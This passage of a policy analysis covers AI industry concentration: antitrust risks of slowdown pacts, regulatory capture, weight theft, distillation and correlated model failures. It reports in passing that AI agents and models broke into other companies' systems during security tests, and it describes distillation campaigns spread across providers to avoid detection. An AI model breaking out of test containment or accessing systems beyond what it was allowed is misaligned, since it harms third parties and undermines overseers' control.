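National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978) is the precedent that most directly threatens an agreement to slow down. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing otherwise.

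Developers who say that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought the product. That distinction is weaker than it looks, since a badly designed bridge also endangers drivers who did not hire the engineer. The scope of the restriction may distinguish the cases better, because the engineers' ban covered both simple and complicated projects, while a pause could cover only models that failed a specific test.

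Good motives may not help developers much in defending an agreement to slow down. In FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990), lawyers in Washington had refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. Higher fees might have improved the defence of poor people, but the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se.

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. For more than five years they coordinated the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides, and how far a car could go between refills. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The companies had not fixed prices or divided up customers, so the case showed that an agreement to limit technical development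 can by itself be illegal under European law.

The carmakers had agreed to make their products worse for the public, whereas developers who agreed to slow down would be trying to make theirs safer. The closest AI equivalent to the carmakers' agreement would be a promise not to do more safety testing than the law requires. But a cap on capability also limits technical development, as the carmakers' agreement did. The Commission did tell the carmakers that they could standardise the AdBlue filler neck, discuss quality standards for the fluid and develop dosing software together. That suggests AI developers could lawfully work together on research and standards but could not agree to a cap.

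One reply is that preventing a catastrophe preserves output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI will produce benefits worth 100 a year for twenty years unless a catastrophe ends them at the start. A six-month pause forgoes 50, so it increases total expected output if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 2.5 percentage points (50 out of 2,000). Unlike the engineers' argument, this one is based on antitrust law's own standard. But a court would need evidence that the pause reduces the risk by that much, and the developers themselves disagree about how large the danger is.

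Another reply is that the limit is ancillary, meaning that it serves a lawful collaboration and is reasonably necessary to it. Courts apply the rule of reason to such limits. Two developers that test an unreleased model together could agree not to release it until the tests are finished, because an early release would defeat the purpose of testing it first. A year-long cap on training is harder to defend this way, because the developers could do safety research together without the cap.

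The NCAA case gives both replies some support. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football games, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some rules, but it still struck down the limit.

### Buist v. Anthropic

A court may soon have to consider these questions. On 18 September 2026, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in northern California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription to one of these services since 12 September, according to the news site Arab48. Amodei published his essay on pacing that day. Meta, whose chief executive rejected a slowdown, is not a defendant.

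The plaintiffs argue that subscribers get less for their money if the companies agree to improve their products more slowly. They want treble damages and a court order against joint limits on the pace of development, computing power or release dates, though each company could still slow down by itself. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down for safety, but call the alleged agreement a "shortcut". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told CBS News that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

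*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and same-day replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew about the legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

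This is thin evidence of an agreement to slow down. The public replies set no speed limit, start date or penalty, and "Dario is right" may just mean that Musk agreed with Amodei. Lehane was talking about work on safety, which can be lawful. The private talks might have gone further, and the plaintiffs may learn more if the judge lets them demand internal documents.

The plaintiffs would also have to show that an agreement made their subscriptions worse. OpenAI paused training in September after its own security incident, and three of the four defendants released new flagship models in November. Suppose the plaintiffs won and, again using invented numbers, ten million subscribers had each lost a dollar's worth of improvement a month for a year. The damages would be $120 million, tripled to $360 million, and any one defendant could be liable for the whole amount.

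The reported disputes have so far been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let the company separate itself, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). The judge has not decided whether the companies agreed to slow down, or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

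### The charge that it is a cartel

David Sacks, the presidential adviser, answered Amodei and Altman the day after the essay appeared. He wrote that they should "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints the post, in which he calls the two companies a duopoly and tells them to stop pretending they need an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel". He also thinks they have selfish reasons to slow down, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge liability and customers want reliable models. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) summarizes Sacks's alternative as product liability instead of an approval regime.

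Sacks is right that any company may slow down by itself. But a lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, and liability is a weak deterrent against the largest accidents. If Anthropic and OpenAI were a duopoly, they might both slow down without an agreement by watching each other. That would be harder with Google equally close to the frontier.

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies. Speaking for himself, he said that companies which ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time want "barriers to entry" to protect their position. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, similarly argued that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds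 that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to Anthropic.

Some of these critics are open to cooperation on safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" but also proposes a way to structure safety talks. Other antitrust experts say that existing law already allows companies to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe. That claim is more plausible for safety talks than for a cap on training. Altman's statement that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption was about starting safety work, so it does not settle whether the companies could lawfully cap their pace without one.

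The cartel charge has a sound economic basis. Developers spend billions on training partly because their rivals do, and would save money if everyone slowed down. Slower progress could also let them keep prices higher for longer. In Gan's scenario, the rule that maximises the labs' joint profits also removes most of the danger. A profitable slowdown could therefore be a cartel, a real safety measure, or both, so the companies' motives are a poor test. A more useful test would be whether an agreement affects prices or existing products, applies only to dangerous models, ends on a set date and still lets new companies catch up.

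### Proposed changes to the law

The mildest proposal is new guidance. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaborations between competitors, which dated from 2000. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several submissions asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. Felstead wants the new text to explain when the rule of reason would apply to a pause.

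Restoring the old guidelines would do little for the leading developers. The guidelines' "safety zones" covered collaborations whose participants together held at most 20% of a market, or research collaborations that left at least three comparable independent efforts outside. A pact between the leading American labs would probably fail both tests. Concentration may make an agreement easier to reach, but it also makes antitrust agencies more suspicious of it.

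Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. A favourable answer would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. Informal encouragement from officials would give even less protection. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), the Supreme Court said that oil companies had no immunity even if officials had tacitly approved their scheme.

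Congress has already given some joint research partial protection from antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984 and later expanded, guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures. It also limits damages to actual losses if the companies notify the government. Joint safety tests could qualify, but the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending it to cover restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, if they have a transparent process, a time limit and a review. He also proposes copying a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cybersecurity threats without breaking antitrust law.

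Senator Adam Schiff went further in July 2026, when he published the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill he wrote with Senator Jim Banks. It would let companies share information about serious AI risks, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human oversight. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI without needing approval, as long as they first told the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

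If companies were sued over an agreement, the bill would require them to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, with at most an insubstantial part of their action serving another purpose. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase AI risks overall, for example because it let a more reckless developer take the lead.

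These conditions address part of the cartel charge, but they have weaknesses. A plaintiff could use Sacks's argument about liability to claim that safety was not the exclusive purpose, and the companies might have to fight a long lawsuit to prove that it was. The notices would also be confidential, so customers and smaller rivals could not use them to learn what the companies had agreed. The bill sets no time limit for a slowdown, whereas Felstead's amendment would include one.

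Congress had not enacted an exemption when the Buist plaintiffs sued. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. As the title indicates, the administration was hostile.

Felstead prefers a law that requires every frontier developer to stop when its models reach a specified level of danger. Companies that obey such a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. In June, he saw no sign that Congress would pass one soon. A US exemption for voluntary agreements would not fully protect American developers, because they also sell their models in Europe, where the Commission could still investigate an agreement to limit technical development.

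## Are a few large developers easier to regulate, or better able to capture the regulator?

A law that made every frontier developer stop at a set level of danger would avoid most of the antitrust problem, but an agency would have to enforce it. The agency could put inspectors inside five developers far more easily than inside fifty. However, five rich companies can also organise and lobby more easily than fifty small ones, so they may be better able to influence the agency in their favour.

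### What it costs to supervise a developer

For each developer, inspectors have to learn how it trains its models, get access to unreleased ones and read internal records, and little of this work carries over to the next developer. Few people can do it, and Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute notes in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* that less than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government. The federal body that tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out the president's AI action plan.

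If CAISI spent its whole current budget of $15 million on inspection, it would have $3 million for each of the five American frontier developers. That would pay for ten specialists per company, at an assumed $300,000 each. The same budget would pay for only about one specialist per company if CAISI had to cover all 47 language-model developers that the OECD counted. Even ten may be too few for a company like OpenAI, which took in $15 million roughly every ten hours in 2025.

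A merger saves inspectors' time only if it reduces what they have to inspect. If two developers merge but keep both training programmes, the inspectors have nearly as much to do as before.

Having few developers also lets a regulator tailor its demands by reviewing a safety case from each one, which is a documented argument that its system is safe, with evidence for each step. A developer might argue that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon because its safeguards block such requests, and include the results of attempts to break them. The regulator then looks for holes in the argument. This suits a technology for which nobody knows the right tests, but experts must spend time on every model. Gan uses an AI Futures Project forecast for an industry of three developers, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The project's forecasters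 judged that this would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, but that is an informed guess.

Some current laws focus on large developers by setting thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Illinois's frontier AI measure, SB 315, uses the developer's revenue instead. Thresholds partly answer Sacks's complaint that only big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of regulation, because a newcomer doesn't face the heaviest duties until it crosses the threshold.

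But thresholds work only if the dangerous models come from companies above them. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is a third of the EU threshold, yet V3 is well beyond GPT-4. The Commission can lower the threshold or designate a model below it, but it first has to notice the model. A revenue threshold could miss a start-up that raises billions and trains a frontier model before selling anything.

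### Why small industries lobby well

Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often get their way in politics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blocking a safety rule would save an industry $1 billion and that the campaign against it would cost $150 million. With five equal firms, each saves $200 million, so any one of them would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign. With fifty, each saves $20 million and would rather let the others pay. The public is even harder to organise. If the rule is worth $2 billion in total to 250 million adults, each has $8 at stake, which is too little for most people to write to Congress.

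Companies may also want regulation. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries seek rules that keep newcomers out, and that politicians supply them in return for votes and money. Ferguson is similarly suspicious of AI companies that ask for new rules and an antitrust exemption together. But a developer that feared a catastrophe might ask for the same rules, so lobbying for them is weak evidence of a developer's motives.

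AI companies and their investors organised for the 2026 midterm elections, as Olson would expect, but they funded opposing sides. Public First, a group backed partly by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter regulation, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its rival, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million in favour of light federal rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a campaign by political funds backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them.

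The clearest contest between the two groups was over Alex Bores, who designed New York's AI law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost the primary. Overall, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates were elected, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. But many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and little record on AI, so these totals are weak evidence of what the money achieved.

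The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that most of the biggest spenders in this election had little to show for their money, including Musk, who gave more than $445 million. An exit poll cited by NDTV Profit found that two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI political funds changed tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Olson's argument is strongest when the public pays little attention, and by November 2026 many voters were paying attention to AI.

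Private negotiations with officials get less attention. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let CAISI's predecessor test their models before release. By the summer of 2026 they were negotiating with several federal agencies over their newest models. Both got what Axios calls "nods from the government" before wide release, although the White House denied approving or disapproving OpenAI's decision. Officials could hardly negotiate like this with thirty companies. But outsiders cannot tell whether the officials were strict. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) therefore asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models.

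The companies did not always get what they wanted in these negotiations. The government put export controls on Anthropic after Amazon, one of its shareholders, reported a way around a model's safeguards. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that an agreed scale for the severity of such flaws might have prevented the controls. Anthropic clearly did not control the government, but the government was also improvising its rules.

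The state is also a customer. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Officials will hesitate to switch off a model that they, or their country's banks and hospitals, rely on. With four comparable suppliers, they can suspend one and move the work to the others, but a sole supplier may be too important to punish. Dependence and close ties can weaken a regulator even without bribes or threats, as critics have argued about Japanese nuclear power and American aircraft certification.

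### Using one developer to check another

A regulator with only one company to supervise also has nothing to compare it with. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), Andrei Shleifer proposed using such comparisons to set prices for local monopolies, such as water companies. A monopoly knows its own costs better than its regulator does, and if it may charge whatever it reports spending, it has no reason to save. Shleifer would instead base each company's price on the costs of similar companies elsewhere. Suppose three water companies have costs of 10, 12 and 20 per unit. The most expensive one may charge only 11, the average of the other two, so it loses 9 on every unit until it cuts its costs. Reporting higher costs does not help it, because its price does not depend on the costs it reports.

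An AI regulator could check developers' claims about costs in a similar way. OpenAI's new monitoring reportedly uses about 20% extra computing power. If OpenAI said that closer monitoring would be too expensive, a regulator that supervised only OpenAI would have to trust the company or pay engineers to check. If Anthropic monitored equally thoroughly with 8% extra (an invented figure), the regulator could ask OpenAI to explain the difference. OpenAI might have a good reason, such as a different kind of model, but it could no longer claim that no developer can monitor as thoroughly with less computing power.

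This makes the last few mergers the most harmful to supervision. Going from five developers to four saves up to a fifth of the inspection work, and the regulator can still compare each developer with three others. When two become one, the regulator saves at most half the work and has no other developer left for comparison. A regulator short of inspectors therefore has good reason to prefer five developers to fifty, but much less reason to prefer one developer to three.

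Shleifer recognised that companies could defeat the scheme by colluding, for example by all reporting high costs. Collusion is easier when there are few companies. Comparing developers also fails if they all skip the same precaution, because then none of them looks careless.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows both the advantages and the dangers of a small industry. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. All five American frontier developers accepted the same text, which would have been much harder to achieve with fifty developers.

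Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of controls and audits that each company promises. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

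The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord's text says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, dismissed the accord, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

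The accord also makes little use of the chance to compare developers. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or testing method, and Gan adds that it does not require companies to publish the results. Each of the five companies' auditors could therefore measure something different and report it only to that company's board. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards, which gives them the influence over their own rules that Stigler warned about. Common tests, with results sent to one agency, would fix much of this at little cost.

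Even good audits might not slow the race. In the three-lab scenario, Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% of its computing power to 25%, to see how much audits could achieve by increasing safety research. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. But because each month of development is now less dangerous, the labs have less reason to wait, and they raise capability research from 50% to 75%. By Gan's formula, takeoff then lasts about 16 months instead of 18. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

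A drop of 21 percentage points would still be a huge gain, if audits could produce it. The accord does not require any particular share for safety, so a fivefold increase is a generous assumption. But Gan's model leaves out the direct effects of audits. An auditor who finds that an AI model can escape its controls might prevent a disaster without any extra safety research.

### The FTC's investigation

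The day after the signing, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies over risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the investigation began that summer. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigation covers the whole industry and includes METR, a research group that both companies have used to analyse safety incidents.

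On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company filed to sell shares to the public. An FTC spokesperson told Curi (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026) that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. By 4 November the agency had announced no enforcement action and no dates for testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

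The investigation is some evidence that these companies are not too important to challenge, though a government gives up much less by asking questions than by suspending a model. A company would also have to influence more than one enforcer. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws.

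A small industry also makes it easier for a government to single out a company it dislikes, and a regulator that does so can fail the public by serving politicians rather than companies. Anthropic warned investors to expect disproportionate scrutiny, and Curi thinks the FTC's focus on the company appears to confirm this. Ferguson also co-chairs a presidential task force on AI, which Engadget describes as aimed more at American leadership in the industry than at regulation.

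The FTC's powers could give the accord some of the force it lacks. The agency can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that falsely told customers it had carried out the promised audits might face a penalty. But the FTC would first have to learn of the deception, and the accord does not require auditors to report anything to the agency.

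## Are fewer developers easier to secure, and do they fail together?

Even a careful and well-supervised developer can have its model stolen. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are stored in files. Anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. With fewer developers, there are fewer sets of weights to guard, but each set may be more valuable to steal.

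### Guarding the weights

People who work on this problem mostly use a scale from a 2024 RAND report. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are based on the kind of attacker a developer could stop. A company at SL1 can stop amateurs, and one at SL3 can stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for the top level, defines SL5 as security that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable hackers. That is hard to achieve because there are many ways to attack; the RAND report counts 38, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

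The FAR.AI speaker guessed that most frontier developers had just about finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, but stressed that nobody states these levels publicly. If the guess is roughly right, a leading intelligence agency could probably steal from any of them.

Against an attacker that strong, the number of developers hardly matters. If each attempted theft has a 90% chance of success, the attacker will steal at least one model 90% of the time if there is one developer and almost always if there are five. The number matters much more against moderately capable attackers. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of losing its weights, the chance that at least one does is 41%. Merging them into one company would be safer as long as being a more valuable target did not raise its risk above 41%.

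Those figures are based on the assumption that every developer's model is equally worth stealing. In late 2026 that was nearly true of the top three developers, so a thief could choose whichever had the weakest security. Excellent security at two of them would not stop the thief from stealing a frontier model from the third.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note its authors call rough, examines the extreme case in which all Western developers merge. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and probably the government's best protection. But it might also provoke more serious attacks, and earlier, before its defences were ready. Some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings rather than companies, so a big enough project could be harder to defend than several small ones.

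Forethought leaves open whether a merger would make theft less likely overall. A merger would probably protect better against less capable thieves than against China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to attack a merged one. Separate developers might reach a similar level of security if the government protected them all or made strong security a condition of doing business. The companies might also pay for it themselves, because their potential profits are so large.

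Some of the benefit of this security lasts only months. Criminals who cannot steal a model can wait for open-weight models to become as good at hacking, unless developers stop releasing weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also get many of a model's abilities without access to its weights. It can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

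Securing a model's weights does not prevent distillation, because a copy can be trained on the answers the developer sells. The copy may also be less safe than the original. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a second model can learn advanced skills without the safeguards that control their use. Even harmless answers about coding might teach a model skills that help with cyberattacks.

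Distillation still gives a rival less than theft would. It cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the copier still needs advanced computing power, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times).

Having several developers makes distillation harder to spot. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) accuses six Chinese companies of copying American models and describes how they spread their requests over several providers to avoid detection. Suppose a copier needs 8 million answers and any developer would notice if it took 3 million. A single developer would notice the copying, but with four developers the copier can take 2 million answers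 from each without being noticed. The four developers could still see all 8 million by comparing their records. The agencies recommend this, and sharing security information carries little antitrust risk.

NSA, CISA and FBI also call DeepSeek's published training cost misleading because it omits the cost of the data the company got through distillation. If they are right, DeepSeek is weaker evidence that newcomers can catch up cheaply, since it needed the leaders' models to copy from. But the agencies' list of models they say DeepSeek copied to train V3 and R1 includes GPT-5, which came out months after both, so part of the list must be wrong or refer to later versions.

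When one developer improves its defences, copiers may move to another. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence of a 90% to 99% drop in the data copiers collect. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* repeats a report that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. The report relies on anonymous sources and nobody has published technical evidence for it, but the move would make sense. OpenAI has since tightened its defences. In an internal test, attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning worked 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

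If there were only one developer, copiers could not turn to another. A minimum standard for all developers would have much the same effect without a merger.

### When one failure is enough, and when one survivor is

If a stolen model can help someone build a biological weapon, one theft is enough to create that danger, even if four other developers kept their models safe. Likewise, one AI system escaping human control is enough if nobody can stop it. Other failures do damage mainly when every developer fails together. If one developer's model stops working, for instance, its customers can use another's.

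Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of a fatal flaw. In the middle columns of this table, the flaws are unrelated. In the last two columns, there is a 50% chance that all the developers rely on the same method, in which case either all of them have the flaw or none does.

| Developers | At least one fails, unrelated flaws | All fail, unrelated flaws | At least one fails, half shared | All fail, half shared |
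|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% | 19% | 5% |
| 6 | 47% | 0.0001% | 28% | 5% |

Having more developers therefore raises the risk of disaster if one failure is enough to cause it, and lowers the risk if one survivor is enough to prevent it. Shared flaws bring both probabilities back towards 10%, but the probability that all developers fail changes proportionally much more. If there is a 1% chance that all six developers share a method, the probability that at least one fails falls only from 47% to 46%, while the probability that all six fail rises from 0.0001% to 0.1%, a thousand times as high.

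Every developer in the table has the same risk, which makes having fewer developers look safer when one failure is enough to cause harm. If dividing the industry made each developer more careful, six could be as safe as one, but only if each developer's risk fell to about 1.7%. If racing made them less careful, the gap between six developers and one would be wider than the table shows.

### How alike are different developers' models?

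Nobody has measured how often different developers' models share a fatal flaw. The only evidence is indirect, from studies of how often models make the same mistakes on tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

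More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is a problem for anyone who relies on several frontier developers to have unrelated flaws. However, part of the pattern may come from errors in the answer key, because when the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

Buying from a different company added little variety. After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company were only about 2 percentage points more likely to share a wrong answer than two from different companies on the first set, and about 7 points more likely on the second. A merger might therefore reduce diversity only slightly if the merged company kept training both models, and not by much even if it dropped one.

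Newer work supports the main finding. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on ten sets of questions. They measured how much more often than chance two models gave the same wrong answer, after adjusting for wrong answers that nearly every model tends to give. On their scale, 0 means no more often than chance and 1 means the two models always fail together in the same way.

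They also measured how similar the models' writing was by testing how much space a file-compression program saves when it compresses two models' answers together. The most similar pairs averaged 0.17 on the failure scale, and the least similar averaged 0.09. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not help to find pairs that failed separately. Even the models that looked most different failed together more often than chance. If 10% of the risk of a fatal flaw were shared in the same way as in the table above, there would be about a 1% chance that all six developers fail and about a 43% chance that at least one does.

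*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher figure. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. By the usual formula, averaging three such forecasts is about as useful as averaging 1.2 independent ones (3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77)).

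This probably overstates how much the models think alike. Spiro measured each error as the gap between the forecast and what happened. If three independent forecasters all say 50%, and half of the events happen, their errors are perfectly correlated even though none copied another or made an avoidable mistake. The models are also old. But people's forecasts were much better on the same questions, so the models shared some real mistakes. All three overestimated the chance of a "yes".

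A model that avoids the others' failure is also of little use if nobody can tell which one it is. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on the same legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right. Having several developers could therefore help users more when a failure is obvious, such as an outage, than when it looks like a good answer.

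### One contractor and four developers

Developers can also fail together because they use the same supplier. In September 2026, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a security test in May. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed similar breaches. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all four cases involved the testing company Irregular, which confirmed that they were part of the same issue. Meta said a "misconfiguration" by the tester had connected its model to the internet, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing*.

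Four competing developers, including the three with the most capable models, had relied on one contractor, Irregular, to keep a dangerous test contained. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, also co-wrote the RAND report whose security levels the industry uses. This overlap shows how few outside experts have the skills for this work, but it is not a sign of wrongdoing.

Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July, according to its statement in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. A shared supplier can at least warn all its customers at once. But the developers told the public separately, over seven weeks, so one supplier's mistake looked like several unrelated accidents. Constantin argues that this made the problem seem mostly about what the models could do, when it was largely about how the companies managed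 a supplier.

Merging the developers would not have prevented this. Using several contractors would have made it less likely that all four developers had the same accident, though each extra contractor could also have made a mistake. Several contractors are clearly better for finding dangers, because if two of them test the same model, only one has to notice a dangerous ability. If one contractor tests every model and misses that ability, all the developers may release models that have it.

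Developers also share bigger suppliers. Nvidia's chips train most models, and three companies dominate cloud computing. Splitting a developer in two adds little protection if both halves rent computers from the same company.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows how far a supplier's mistake can spread. The security company sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Passengers could not always switch to a rival airline, because some rivals used the same software. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but many customers had to repair their computers one by one.

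An AI developer could probably reverse a bad update faster, since most customers use models that run on computers the developer controls. But the damage might be wider, because a bad update from a developer with a third of the market would affect far more than 1% of users. If three developers of equal size each have an independent 10% chance of an outage, the average share of customers who lose service is 10%, the same as under a monopoly with that risk. The chance of at least one outage rises to 27%, while the chance of a total outage falls to 0.1%. Having three developers is safer only if customers can switch in time or if a total outage does more than three times the damage of an outage at one developer.

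### Do several developers mean several approaches to alignment?

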